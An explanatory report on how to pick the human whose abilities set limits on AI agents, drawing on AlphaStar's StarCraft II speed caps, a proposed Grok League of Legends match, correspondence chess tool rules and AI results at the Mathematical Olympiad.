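# Choosing the reference human for AI agent limits: fair competition, human oversight and legibility

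## Why a limit on an AI agent needs a reference human

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions, in a game or on a computer, without a person directing each one. Agents can often act faster and more precisely than people, and many copies of one agent can work at the same time. Developers, contest organisers and safety researchers have therefore proposed limits, which are caps on measurable aspects of an agent's behaviour, such as the number of commands it issues in a minute, the delay before it responds, or the number of copies running at once. Some proposals base the cap on human ability, for example by requiring the agent to go "no faster than a human".

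Elon Musk proposed a cap of this kind in November 2025. He wanted Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, to play the best human team at League of Legends, an online game in which two teams of five fight over a map in real time. *TLoL* (2025), a blog post about AI systems for the game, quotes his conditions. Grok would watch the monitor through a camera, seeing no more than a person with 20/20 vision would, and it would have "Reaction latency and click rate no faster than human." Any optician can test for 20/20 vision, but the condition on speed includes no number or standard.

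Journalists described Musk's cap in different ways. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) described it as "average human capabilities", while IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* set it at a professional player's reaction and clicking speed. Asia Business Daily's *A Historic Showdown Since "Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo"* mentioned only human-level delays and click speeds and, like Musk, did not specify which human. An agent limited to an average player's speed would play a very different match from one limited to a professional's. The match had no confirmed date in April 2026, and in November Musk was still talking about Grok 5 as a future model, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

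The reference human is the person whose abilities set the number in a limit. It may be a real person, such as the opponent in a match, or a statistical one, such as the median office worker. The choice matters because human abilities vary widely, for example in how fast people play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players command armies in real time. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) reports averaging 50 actions per minute in one match. Very fast players keep up well over 300 for several minutes and pass 600 in five-second bursts. A person who holds down one key on a computer with altered settings can reach 6,000, which is 120 times Korzekwa's average.

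The figure of 6,000 comes from equipment, so the description of a reference human should include equipment too. An unaided human uses only the ordinary interface (screen, keyboard, mouse), with no software that decides, reacts or repeats actions on the person's behalf. A tool-equipped human also has software that does one of those things, or that calculates. Someone using a mouse still counts as unaided because the mouse only carries out a choice the person has already made, at the moment they make it. When software picks the action, triggers it in response to an event, or turns one keypress into fifty, the resulting speed no longer measures the person's own speed.

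Key repeat is hard to classify. Every ordinary computer repeats a letter when someone holds the key down, and professional StarCraft players use this to give the same order to many units. Strictly, key repeat counts as a tool under the definition, because the operating system repeats the action. A rule-writer could reasonably treat the factory setting as part of the keyboard and a setting of 100 repeats per second as a tool, provided this distinction is written into the rule.

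### The parts of a limit

A limit that names the person and the equipment still doesn't give a number. A complete limit has five parts, and "no faster than a human" specifies none of them.

| Part | What it fixes | Possible readings of "no faster than a human" |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What someone counts or times | All commands; only commands that change something; the delay between an event and the response |
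| Time window | The stretch over which the count runs | Five seconds; a minute; a whole match |
| Population | Whose performance supplies the data | Average players; professionals; the one opponent |
| Equipment | What those people use | Mouse and keyboard; mouse, keyboard and software that repeats commands |
| Statistic | Which figure to take from the data | The mean; the 95th percentile; the highest value on record |

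Let A(t, t + w) be the number of actions of the chosen kind that the agent takes between time t and time t + w, where w is the length of the window. A cap on speed requires that A(t, t + w) ≤ N for every t. N is the chosen statistic of the same count, over a window of the same length, for the chosen population with the chosen equipment. A cap on reaction speed requires the agent's delay to be at least D, which comes from human delays in the same way.

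The effect of a cap depends on the window over which actions are counted. If a cap of 300 actions per minute is counted over a full minute, an agent can sit idle for 59 seconds and then take all 300 actions in one second without breaking the rule. Counting over five seconds prevents this by allowing only 25 actions per window, but it also rules out the bursts of about 50 actions in five seconds that fast humans produce. Raising the five-second cap to 50 lets the agent keep up 600 actions a minute for the whole match, which Korzekwa's fast players manage only in bursts. A cap that follows human play therefore needs at least two windows, a short one with a high rate and a long one with a lower rate. Korzekwa, who calls the five-second window "somewhat arbitrary", reached a similar view in the comments on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* on the forum LessWrong, saying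 that human-like play needs two or three parameters for speed alone.

The choice of quantity can matter just as much. *Fakerの「7秒で20回カメラ切り替え」動画が話題に* (飯田, 2026) describes a clip from November 2026 in which the League of Legends champion Lee Sang-hyeok, who plays as Faker, switches his camera view 20 times in seven seconds. That is a rate of about 170 switches a minute, though the clip doesn't show that he could keep it up for a minute. The tool that Korzekwa used to count StarCraft actions leaves out camera movements, so a similar counting rule would include none of Faker's switches.

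Useless actions raise the opposite problem. Korzekwa averaged 130 actions per minute in a match with a lot of deliberate, pointless clicking and 50 in an ordinary match, and judged that both went about equally well. If the human data include such clicks and the agent never wastes one, a cap at the human figure lets the agent take more useful actions than any of the people who supplied the data.

The term "statistic" also leaves a choice open, because human speed varies between people and from moment to moment. "Expert human speed" could mean the peak speed of a typical professional or the typical speed of the fastest professional.

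### Human limits as a safety measure

Most of the examples so far come from games, where limits make a match fair, but human limits have also been proposed for safety. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) calls an AI "artificially stupid" at a task when its designers deliberately limit it to match a human's ability at that task. Designers had already made chatbots that typed with errors to pass for people, and video-game enemies that missed their first shot so that the player could tell where the attack came from without being hurt. Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed using such limits on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. They wanted to keep it at or below the ability of "an average person" so that people would not lose control of it.

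They suggested delaying the machine by about 100 milliseconds, because the brain takes up to that long to process a complex image. They also suggested slowing its decisions as the choice becomes more complex, following Hick's law, a finding from psychology that people's decision time grows linearly with the entropy of the alternatives. The law is T = a + bH, where T is the decision time, a and b are constants, and H is the entropy in bits. With n equally likely options, H is log₂ n, so going from two options to sixteen raises H from 1 to 4 and quadruples bH, the part of the delay that depends on the choice.

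Other recommendations concern memory, and here the reference human is harder to identify. Trazzi and Yampolskiy cited the classic estimate that people hold about seven items in working memory, then proposed that the machine's short-term store should hold two or three. They put the brain's storage capacity at up to 10¹⁵ bits, yet called anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe, a limit more than ten thousand times smaller. Their reason was that the English Wikipedia, compressed, took up about 12 gigabytes, and a machine with permanent access to it would have all human knowledge at hand. The limit therefore comes from a decision that the reference human has no encyclopedia within reach, not from a measurement of the brain. A person with a web browser would exceed it, and so would any agent that can search the web.

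They acknowledged that the plan assumed AGI would arrive as a neural-network emulation of the brain, that such tight constraints might be incompatible with general intelligence, and that the plan offered no route to a safe system more capable than people. They also saw that capping computing operations would not be enough, because the brain's methods may not be efficient and a machine with better ones could do more with fewer operations. That is a good reason to limit what an agent does rather than the hardware it runs on.

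In a later article, *Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2020) made a more modest request for a shared, standardised collection of data on human limits, where a researcher could look up the figure for a given task. They wrote that for many tasks no such data existed, and that the existing data was scattered. Such a collection would give researchers a standard reference for click rates, as the eye chart does for vision. It would still hold many figures for each task, one for every combination of population, equipment, window and statistic, and a researcher would need a reason to pick one.

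### What the limit is for

The purpose of the limit is the obvious place to look for that reason. People had already begun to look there in 2019, when they argued about AlphaStar, a StarCraft agent from the AI company DeepMind. AlphaStar had beaten two professional players in December 2018, and critics complained that it won through superhuman speed and accuracy. In the LessWrong comments on Korzekwa's article, readers gave at least three reasons for limiting such a system.

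One commenter distinguished caps meant for fairness from caps meant for "aesthetics". A fair cap should match the human player in every respect, including useful actions, reaction time, camera control and clicking accuracy, which takes an enormous amount of calibration. An aesthetic cap should make the agent's play enjoyable to watch and interesting to analyse, and its constraints need not resemble a human's. The commenter thought that delaying the agent's signals by 400 to 500 milliseconds might be enough on its own, since very fast clicking is of little use to a player who sees everything late. This delay is chosen for its expected effect on the game, so it needs no reference human.

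Others saw the cap as a way to remove speed as a confounding factor, so that a win is evidence of better strategy. This purpose needs a reference human, but a rough one is good enough. One participant advised estimating the human level by eye and deliberately setting the cap slightly below it, because if the agent still wins, hardly anyone can attribute the win to speed. A cap below the human level would be a flaw in a fair match, but it makes a win more informative in an experiment about strategy.

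A former semi-professional player objected to the whole debate, arguing that thinking fast is the skill that separates professionals from amateurs and that critics can always find another difference to object to. Once actions per minute are capped, they can object to the precision of the clicks, and once the mouse is simulated, they can point out that human eyes cannot take in the whole screen at once. This is a serious problem for fairness, because matching an agent perfectly to a human has no natural stopping point short of building the agent a body. It is much less of a problem for measurement, where the experimenter can set the cap low and leave the remaining differences alone.

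All of these people were talking about a single game. This report examines a broader claim, that the purpose of a limit determines which human's abilities should set its number. The argument is that a limit works when the agent's behaviour stands in the right relation to what a particular person can do, and the purpose determines who that person is.

In a contest, the reference human is the rival. NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話* reported a television interview in which Faker, whom many expect to face Grok, said a match would lose its meaning if an AI could dodge every attack in 0.0 seconds. He said both sides should play to the same standard of reaction speed, so that judgement and strategic movement decide the result. On this reasoning, if the rules let the rival use software, the agent's limit should take that software into account.

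When a limit is meant for safety, the reference human is the overseer, who is responsible for noticing an agent's harmful actions and stopping them in time. The relevant abilities are therefore unaided human speed and attention. When the limit is meant for legibility, which is how easily a person can tell what an agent is doing, why, and what it will do next, the reference human is an observer, who only needs to follow what the agent does and may have no power to stop it.

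The rival is the only one of these people doing the same task as the agent, so a player's actions per minute are a sensible starting point for capping the player's opponent. They are a poor guide to how many of somebody else's actions a person can check in a minute, and software that lets a player issue commands faster doesn't help a supervisor notice a bad one. Trazzi and Yampolskiy compared the AI with a person doing the AI's own task, although their aim was control. That comparison makes sense if the danger lies in the machine's overall ability, but a delay of 100 milliseconds is almost no help to a supervisor ready to switch the machine off.

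No single published work appears to make the whole claim. The part about rivals comes mostly from people who play and analyse games, the part about overseers from research on how people supervise automatic systems, and the part about observers from work on making machine behaviour understandable. A reader could accept each part and still reject the whole, for instance by arguing that if a rival may use software, an overseer may too.

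## Limits for fair contests: which tools the human rival may use

To set fair limits for an agent in a match against a person, an organiser can decide what the contest should test, list the things that should not affect the result, list the tools that human entrants may use, and then match the agent's tools to that list. For example, a chess tournament might be meant to test how well each player chooses moves. A steady hand should make no difference, so the agent doesn't need a robot arm. Human entrants may not consult books or computers during a game, so the agent may not consult an outside database or a second program. The organiser doesn't restrict the agent's own way of choosing moves, because the tournament is meant to test that.

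### What should not affect the result

Most arguments about fairness concern the second step. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviews famous matches between people and programs, and the complaints that followed. It starts from a common view in sport that a competition is unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. Strength should help a weightlifter win, for example, but chess would be unfair if players could earn extra pieces by lifting weights. Players of the same game can disagree about which circumstances should matter. Some online games, for instance, let people buy items with real money to use against opponents, which is controversial.

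Canaan and colleagues borrow an idea from Stone and colleagues, whose rules for fair football between people and robots were meant to preserve "the essence of the game". Under those rules, a robot could not run much faster than a person, and robots could communicate with each other only through sounds that people could hear. If the robots won, most people would agree that they had beaten humans at football rather than at a similar game. The idea works well when people already agree on what the game is about, but it helps less when they disagree, as they do over whether speed is part of the skill in StarCraft.

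Canaan and colleagues sort the usual complaints into seven dimensions of fairness.

| Dimension | What would have to match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side can perceive | A person playing Dota 2 clicks on a unit to see its health; OpenAI's agents received the health of every visible unit at once |
| Output | The available actions, and their speed and precision | A person combines key presses with imprecise mouse movements; an agent may name an ability and a target directly |
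| Experience | Time spent on this game and similar ones | A program can practise against itself day and night |
| Knowledge | Access to facts that others have compiled | IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had tables of openings and endgames |
| Compute | Computing power | A program examines far more positions than a person can |
| Psychological | Exposure to fear, joy and mental fatigue | The Go champion Ke Jie called psychological factors possibly "the weakest part of human beings" |
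| Common sense | Knowledge of the wider world | A person guesses that a cracked wall will break when bombed |

Some of these are hard even to measure. Canaan and colleagues consider comparing compute in watts, but nobody can easily separate the power a brain uses to play a game from the power it uses to keep the body alive. Common sense gave people a large advantage in 2019, but it gives them a much smaller one against a language model that has read about cracked walls.

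The dimensions also matter more in some games than in others. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Go, a person entered the position into the computer and placed the stones on the board. A camera and a robot arm would not have made AlphaGo a better Go player, and they probably would not have made the match fairer. In video games, where speed and a partial view of the map can decide the result, most complaints are about input and output.

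Contests between people usually regulate only input and output, with weight divisions, disability classes and bans on certain drugs. Organisers treat the other five dimensions as part of a player's skill. Spectators admire a champion who knows more openings or stays calmer than the opponent, yet they may call a machine unfair for the same advantages. This double standard has some justification, because a player can hope to close a gap in opening knowledge by studying but cannot learn to examine millions of positions in a second.

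### Giving the human the machine's tools

One way to remove the machine's advantages is to give them to the human too. Most competitive matches between people forbid players to consult opening tables or try out moves on a spare board. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used opening tables and searched through possible future positions, and AlphaGo also simulated future moves. A ban meant to keep the players equal fails when only one of them has to obey it. Removing the program's search would take away much of what makes the program worth playing, so the organiser could instead give the human the same tables and some spare boards.

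The argument also applies to preparation. Deep Blue's team prepared openings with Kasparov in mind, although none of that preparation came up in the 1997 match. Kasparov complained that the team should have given him the computer's earlier games. Canaan and colleagues ask whether a human rival should be able to study many of the agent's games, read a summary of its favourite strategies and perhaps inspect its source code.

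They also connect the argument to the "extended mind", the idea from philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers that it makes little difference to someone's cognitive abilities whether a resource is inside or outside their head. On this view, a memorised opening and an opening in a notebook would deserve the same treatment, and a rule that lets a machine store openings but forbids a person to read them would look arbitrary.

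Sharing tools helps human players less in some games than in others. A person with a spare board can play out a line of chess or Go exactly. This is harder in games with chance or hidden information, and harder still when time and distance are continuous, as in StarCraft, where a spare board would be little help.

It also has a logical limit, which Canaan and colleagues show by taking the argument to its extreme. If any aid can count as part of the player, so can a complete game-playing program. The human could then bring a copy of the opposing program and play every move it recommends. The match would still be called "human versus AI", but the same algorithm would be choosing the moves for both sides.

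A milder version lets the person overrule the program. Someone who always follows the program's advice will play exactly as well as the program, so any difference in the results must come from the moves where the person overrules it. The match then tests whether a person can improve on the program's choices, which may be worth knowing but is a different question from whether the program plays better than a person.

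Restricting the machine can end just as badly if an organiser forbids every technique that seems inherently unfair, such as search or stored tables. Canaan and colleagues compare this with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. Every technique a program uses consists of following instructions or doing calculations, so if the organiser bans them all, no program can show mastery of anything.

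Both extremes suggest that the reference human should have the tools on the contest's permitted list rather than the best tools available, which will eventually include the agent itself or something just as strong. A permitted list can exclude such a program for as long as the contest is meant to test a player's own choice of moves, no matter how cheap or common the program becomes. Canaan and colleagues don't propose this rule, but it avoids the absurd result they describe.

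The rule doesn't settle every dispute, because someone still has to list the permitted tools, and people who disagree about what the contest is for will disagree about the list. This is less of a problem for established games, whose players have usually agreed on a list long before any machine competes.

Applying a human list to a machine also requires some interpretation. A ban on notes covers what a player consults during a game but not what the player remembers. By analogy, whatever training has stored in an agent's neural network counts as memory, and a separate file that the agent searches counts as notes. By the extended-mind argument, this line is a little arbitrary, because a developer could train the contents of the file into the network. An organiser worried about this can let both sides use the same opening table, which is a small change and still leaves each player to choose the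 moves that follow.

### Chess with engines and without

Correspondence chess, in which players send each other moves over days or weeks, allows a wide range of tools. The 2026 rules of the International Correspondence Chess Federation require players to decide their own moves but let them consult any publicly available source first (ICCF, 2026). This includes chess engines, programs that recommend moves, and tablebases, which record the correct result of endgames with only a few pieces left. Players may not ask another person for analysis, except a teammate or captain in a team event. A change for 2026 makes explicit that every event rated by the federation must allow computers.

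The reference for an agent that entered one of these events should therefore be a human who uses tools. The agent could use any public engine or database. Its speed would hardly matter, because rated games on the federation's server allow at least 150 days for 50 moves, or three days per move on average. A limit on copies would still apply, because ICCF forbids anyone to hold several accounts, including automated ones.

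Human players with these tools almost never beat each other. In the 33rd world championship final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025, 126 of the 136 games were draws (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The other ten were wins that followed the sudden death of one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov, and the ten people who received those wins now share the title. The next final began in December 2024. It was 54% finished at the time of Tani's 2026 *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, and every finished game was a draw. The grandmaster Arno Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, says that around 98% of games in many tournaments are draws.

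Results were very different before strong engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, written by a correspondence player, reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field.

Everyone in the modern finals was permitted the same tools, so the contests were fair in that respect, but they did very little to rank the players. Two people with similar engines come close to the match in which one algorithm plays both sides. The draws show that whatever the humans add to their engines is hardly ever enough to win a game. They don't prove that the humans add nothing, because chess may be a draw when both sides play well enough. An organiser who wants to compare people therefore needs a list of permitted tools that is the same for both sides and still leaves the players something to do.

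Organisers have responded by changing the scoring. One tie-break in the ICCF rules gives a point to a player who correctly predicts the opponent's next move. A trial of another system, designed by the retired physicist Venceslav Rutar, began in November 2025 with a tournament of 78 games. Under this system, a draw scores 3–1 in favour of the side with more material, or 2–2 if material is level. These changes don't affect which tools players may use, but they alter what the contest tests, since a player can now gain from guessing well or finishing with an extra pawn.

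A reader commenting on Nickel's article said organisers don't simply ban computers because only statistical programs can monitor their use. If that is right, a ban would mainly handicap the people who obeyed it. The third step of the procedure should therefore put a tool on the forbidden list only if the organiser can tell when someone uses it.

Organisers can set more than one list of permitted tools for the same game. The Correspondence Chess League of America's *Rules of play* divides chess games into two kinds. In "Traditional" games players may consult published works and databases of past games but not engines, and in "Advanced" games they may use engines too. If a language model entered both kinds, a fair limit would let it search a database in either but call an engine only in Advanced games, because its rivals may use engines only there.

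### Ordinary hands in esports

Competitive video game tournaments have been stricter about tools. They had disqualified human players for using a mouse with programmable macros, according to a Motherboard article cited by Canaan and colleagues. A macro is a stored series of actions that a player triggers with a single press. If macros are banned, the reference is an unaided human, because every command has to come from the player's own hand. An agent that can specify an ability, its target and the exact position in one step has something close to a macro, since a person needs several key presses and a mouse movement to do the same.

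The same article criticised OpenAI's Dota 2 agents for playing like a whole team "with programmable mice and telepathy". The procedure would miss the telepathy, because organisers write rules against things that people might actually do, and five people cannot share one mind. An agent could therefore obey every rule written for humans and still have abilities that no permitted tool would give a person. The organiser has to review those abilities separately and decide whether each one should affect the result.

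Musk's terms for a League of Legends match do some of this. They limit the AI's input to what a camera with 20/20 vision would see, and they limit its output by capping reaction time and click rate. They don't give the human players any extra software. If the match also banned macros, as is usual, the reference would be an unaided human, specifically the professionals on the opposing team, playing with an ordinary mouse and keyboard. Capping the AI at an average player's speed would be too strict for a fair match against those professionals.

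Musk's published terms leave out several things that could decide a match. They don't limit how precisely Grok may click. They also don't specify whether one copy of Grok would control all five characters on its team or how five copies would communicate. The football rule suggests running five separate copies and letting them talk only over a voice channel like the one their opponents use. Sheep Esports reports that Grok would have to learn the game by reading and experimenting, but a program can experiment for far more hours than a professional has in a career.

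T1, Faker's team, replied that it was ready. The co-founder of Riot Games, which publishes the game, answered Musk with "Let's Discuss", according to Sheep Esports. Grok 5 was still unreleased in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK, so the match had not taken place.

### Pen, paper and parallel attempts at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, allows little more than pen and paper. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* explains that contestants work alone and have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. In 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for a gold medal, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025).

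Those scores can't be fairly compared with the students' without knowing the conditions behind them. The mathematician Terence Tao, a former IMO gold medallist, wrote at the time that the measured ability of an AI tool can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and help it receives and on how people report the results. In his example, an IMO team leader could give students several days for each problem, access to the internet, or permission to work together and hand in only their best answer. Students who would miss a bronze medal under the normal rules might then win gold.

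Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* explains that AI models often use a "best-of-n" strategy, in which they generate several solutions, grade them and submit only the strongest. It likens this to several students who work independently and then submit one solution between them. If each attempt has a probability p of solving a problem, the attempts are independent, and the solver can always recognise a correct answer, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Six students who each have a one-in-five chance would together solve the problem about 74% of the time. Real attempts are less independent, and graders make mistakes, so the true gain would be smaller.

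A time limit doesn't prevent this, because an agent can make all its attempts at once and still finish within four and a half hours. To match an IMO contestant, the agent therefore needs a limit on parallelism as well as on time and tools. The contestant works alone and may try several approaches in turn, so the agent should run as one copy that may do the same. It should not have access to the internet or proof-checking software.

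Nobody outside the companies could confirm which conditions the models had worked under. The Sizzle, a newsletter, quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the IMO could not validate the methods, how much computing was used or whether any humans were involved. OpenAI also stayed outside the IMO's official programme for AI companies and arranged its own grading. In its announcement, reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog, the company described the model as experimental and said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months, so outsiders could not repeat the test.

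Tao warned against "overly simplistic apples-to-apples comparisons" between models, or between models and students, unless the test used controlled methods that the competitors had not chosen. A contest organiser should therefore fix the list of permitted tools before anyone competes and be able to check that the agent kept to it. The warning applies only to the comparison with the students. A mathematician who wants a theorem proved has no reason to care whether a model found the proof in one attempt or in a thousand.

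### Agreed rules and complete fairness

Canaan and colleagues conclude that no comparison between a person and an AI can be completely fair. To make the two equal in all seven dimensions, a developer would have to build what is essentially a flesh-and-blood human, with a full history of human experiences. They still see value in such matches, partly because a famous win often leads researchers to build systems that need less human expertise or rely less on very fast reactions.

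An obvious reply is that a contest needs only rules that both sides accept, not complete fairness. Two human chess players differ in memory, nerves, coaching and sleep, but the result still counts. Chess officials also made rules for machines without settling the philosophical questions. A 1993 regulation from FIDE, the International Chess Federation, set out the duties of the person operating a computer in a human tournament and allowed the computer to win only special computer prizes. This let people and machines play each other under known conditions without any person losing prize money to a program.

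The reply is right about contests, but Canaan and colleagues mainly dispute a different claim, that winning a game shows human-level intelligence. Agreement between the players can't support that claim, because they can agree to leave out the differences that matter to it. Musk's proposal involves both a contest and a test of intelligence, since he described the match, according to IBTimes Australia, as a step toward testing progress in artificial general intelligence. If T1 accepted the terms and lost, Grok would have won a fair match. But an observer who wanted to judge Grok's intelligence would still need to know how many games it had practised and how much computing it had used, which the terms don't specify.

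## Turning a fair reference into numbers: the StarCraft II matches

Musk's terms for League of Legends give no figures, but DeepMind set numerical limits on AlphaStar. Before the agent played two professionals at StarCraft II in December 2018, DeepMind capped its speed at rates drawn from human play. Critics still considered the agent superhuman, and within a year DeepMind had tightened the cap and narrowed what the agent could see. DeepMind also released replay files, which list every command in a match, so outsiders could count each side's commands.

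Each StarCraft II player starts with a base and a dozen workers, gathers resources, builds an army, and loses when they have no buildings left. The screen shows only part of the map, so players must keep moving their view, called the camera, between the base and the fighting. Playing well requires hundreds of commands a minute, according to *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a thesis by one of the agent's developers.

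### Averages that looked human

The usual measure of a player's speed is actions per minute. It covers selecting units and pressing shortcut keys as well as giving orders, and there is no standard way to count it, as Liquipedia's *Actions per Minute* explains. Some players prefer to count only "effective" actions, leaving out commands that change nothing, such as a second click on an already selected unit.

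AlphaStar won all ten of its December games, five against Dario "TLO" Wünsch and five against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the results in January, reported that the agent averaged 277 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. The agent took 350 milliseconds on average to respond to what it observed. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking or reactions.

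Five days later DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure of 678 was high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. The hotkeys made 678 a poor reference for an unaided human.

After the matches, DeepMind's team said it had capped the agent's actions at a rate of 600 a minute over any five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a full minute. The team had taken these limits from human statistics, and the software ignored any actions above them.

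### What the peaks contained

Korzekwa's 2019 analysis shows why the cap still failed. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar was slower than its human opponent both on average and at its peak. AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute and MaNa averaged 270. In their fastest five seconds, AlphaStar reached a rate of 495 actions per minute and MaNa reached 615.

The actions behind those peaks were very different. MaNa reached his early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. Korzekwa suggests MaNa may have been warming up his fingers or watching two things at once. AlphaStar reached its peak near the end, in the battle that probably decided the game. It steered units around dangerous positions, concentrated fire on the most vulnerable enemies, and used special abilities to lift others off the ground. It had taken few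 actions in the quiet parts of the game, which kept its average low.

Even a skilled player's useful bursts of commands tend to be easier than they look. Korzekwa describes ten seconds in which Serral, then one of the best players in the world, issued 100 commands. About a third came from holding down a key to produce many units of the same kind, and most of the burst was work in his base after the fighting had died down.

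Korzekwa therefore separated combat from everything else. Professionals often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute outside combat, but their combat peaks were mostly between 200 and 350. After discounting pointless clicks and orders to the base, he could not confidently say that any of them exceeded 400 to 450 in combat. AlphaStar's lowest peak in any game it won was almost 500. Across its five games with MaNa, it averaged more than 400 for five seconds of combat 14 times and more than 500 for over five seconds six times, all with perfect accuracy.

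To get the human figures, Korzekwa asked StarCraft players on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals, collected 51 tournament replays, and used 15 of them. For each player he recorded the three highest five-second peaks, noted whether the player was fighting at the time, and added two to four other stretches of combat. He warned that he was no expert and had judged by eye what counted as combat. His software also seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, which matters because each measurement covers only five seconds. Choosing fast players probably raised the human figures, so it is unlikely to have exaggerated AlphaStar's advantage.

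He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match and was probably why the agent won, although he could not prove it. The agent had a second advantage in these games because it could see every visible part of the map at once, without moving a camera.

AlphaStar could do all of this within its cap. The limit of 600 actions per minute over five-second periods was close to the rate fast humans reach when they repeat keys or manage their bases, but the agent could use the same number of actions for precise orders in a battle.

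### How the window changes a battle

A cap of 300 actions per minute, counted only over a full minute, would have been much looser. If an agent spent 50 seconds building its base at three actions a second, it would have 150 actions left for a ten-second battle, a rate of 900 a minute. The same cap counted over five seconds would allow 25 actions in each five-second period, so only 50 in the battle.

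| Rule | Most actions in a ten-second battle | Rate per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 300 a minute, counted over a minute | 150 | 900 |
| AlphaStar's first limits | 100 | 600 |
| 300 a minute, counted over five seconds | 50 | 300 |
| AlphaStar's revised limit, 22 in five seconds | 44 | 264 |

Under the first limits, the agent could take 100 actions during the ten-second battle only if it stayed idle for five seconds before and after, because of the 15-second window. That is a minor restriction for a program that can choose when to attack. A professional who kept up Korzekwa's usual combat peaks for the whole ten seconds would manage between 33 and 58 actions.

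### The revised limits

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the next version of AlphaStar. The researchers wrote that no notion of fairness is universally accepted for real-time matches between people and computers, so they settled the conditions with professional players and employees of Blizzard, the game's maker. The agent now had to move a camera, and it could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute.

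That figure is not comparable with a player's 264 actions per minute. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (October 2019) explained that one agent action could combine selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game's own counter can record as three actions. On that counter, 264 agent actions could appear as 792. However, camera movements counted toward the agent's limit, although the game doesn't count them.

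TLO approved the limits. He said that AlphaStar had "excellent and precise control" but didn't feel superhuman, and that it no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places. His view is valuable because he had felt the difference as an opponent. But he had also advised the team and was an author of the paper, so his approval was not independent.

The agent then played anonymously on Blizzard's public matchmaking service, against people who had agreed to join the experiment but did not know which opponent was the AI. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three playable races, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these conditions did not test how well it would perform against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

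They also compared the agent's speed with that of its human opponents. In each cell below, the agent's figure comes first.

| Race | All actions per minute, mean | Effective actions, mean | Effective actions, 99.9th percentile | Effective actions, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 / 260 | 183 / 174 | 487 / 671 | 571 / 873 |
| Protoss | 205 / 234 | 187 / 165 | 503 / 739 | 587 / 1,814 |
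| Zerg | 259 / 317 | 211 / 205 | 655 / 1,259 | 823 / 4,166 |

On average, the agent was slower than its opponents when Vinyals and colleagues counted every action, but slightly faster when they counted only effective ones. When it played Terran, about 92% of its actions had an effect, compared with 67% of the humans'. Its peak rates were lower than the humans' by both measures, which supports DeepMind's claim that the new cap was stricter than human ability.

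The human peaks are still a doubtful standard. No one gives 4,166 separate orders a minute by hand, so that figure probably comes from a player holding down a key to turn many units into others, with each repeat counted as effective. The table also doesn't separate combat from other play. Korzekwa looked at some replays from the public matches and found peaks of no more than 380, none of them in combat, but he did not repeat his full analysis.

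Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, argued that the revised agent still had a large advantage. Four minutes into one replay, the human was making 461 actions per minute, 48 of them effective, while AlphaStar was making 221, all effective. Across all the Protoss replays, Liu calculated that the agent took 58% more effective actions per minute than its opponents, excluding camera movements.

That percentage is probably too high. Liu started from the game's count of effective actions, 182 for the agent and 154 for the humans, and reduced each by the share of actions that moved the camera. DeepMind's October post says the game's ordinary count already excludes camera movements. If the effective count does too, Liu subtracted them twice, and the agent's real advantage was about 18%.

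### Sight, precision and delay

Liu's other objections don't depend on that calculation. He called the new camera "fake" because the agent could still see and select its own units when they were off the screen. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the agent could target places outside the camera view more accurately than a person can, though it was less accurate than a person inside the view. They thought the agent made little use of these abilities because it had learned from human games. But the camera did make a difference. In a test of agents trained only to imitate people, the version with a camera beat the game's built-in "elite" opponent 87% of the time, compared with 96% for the version without one.

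A cap on rate also doesn't limit precision. Liu describes a moment when Zerglings, which are fast enemy units, attacked AlphaStar's workers, which are weak fighters. A sensible human would have retreated. AlphaStar fought back, picking each injured worker out of a crowd of overlapping units and sending it to safety, and lost none. A person would have had to drag the mouse back and forth for every rescue, with a good chance of selecting the wrong unit, but AlphaStar had no mouse to move and never misclicked. Liu thinks AlphaStar would have avoided some of its riskiest tactics without this accuracy, which means that precision affected its strategy as well as its execution.

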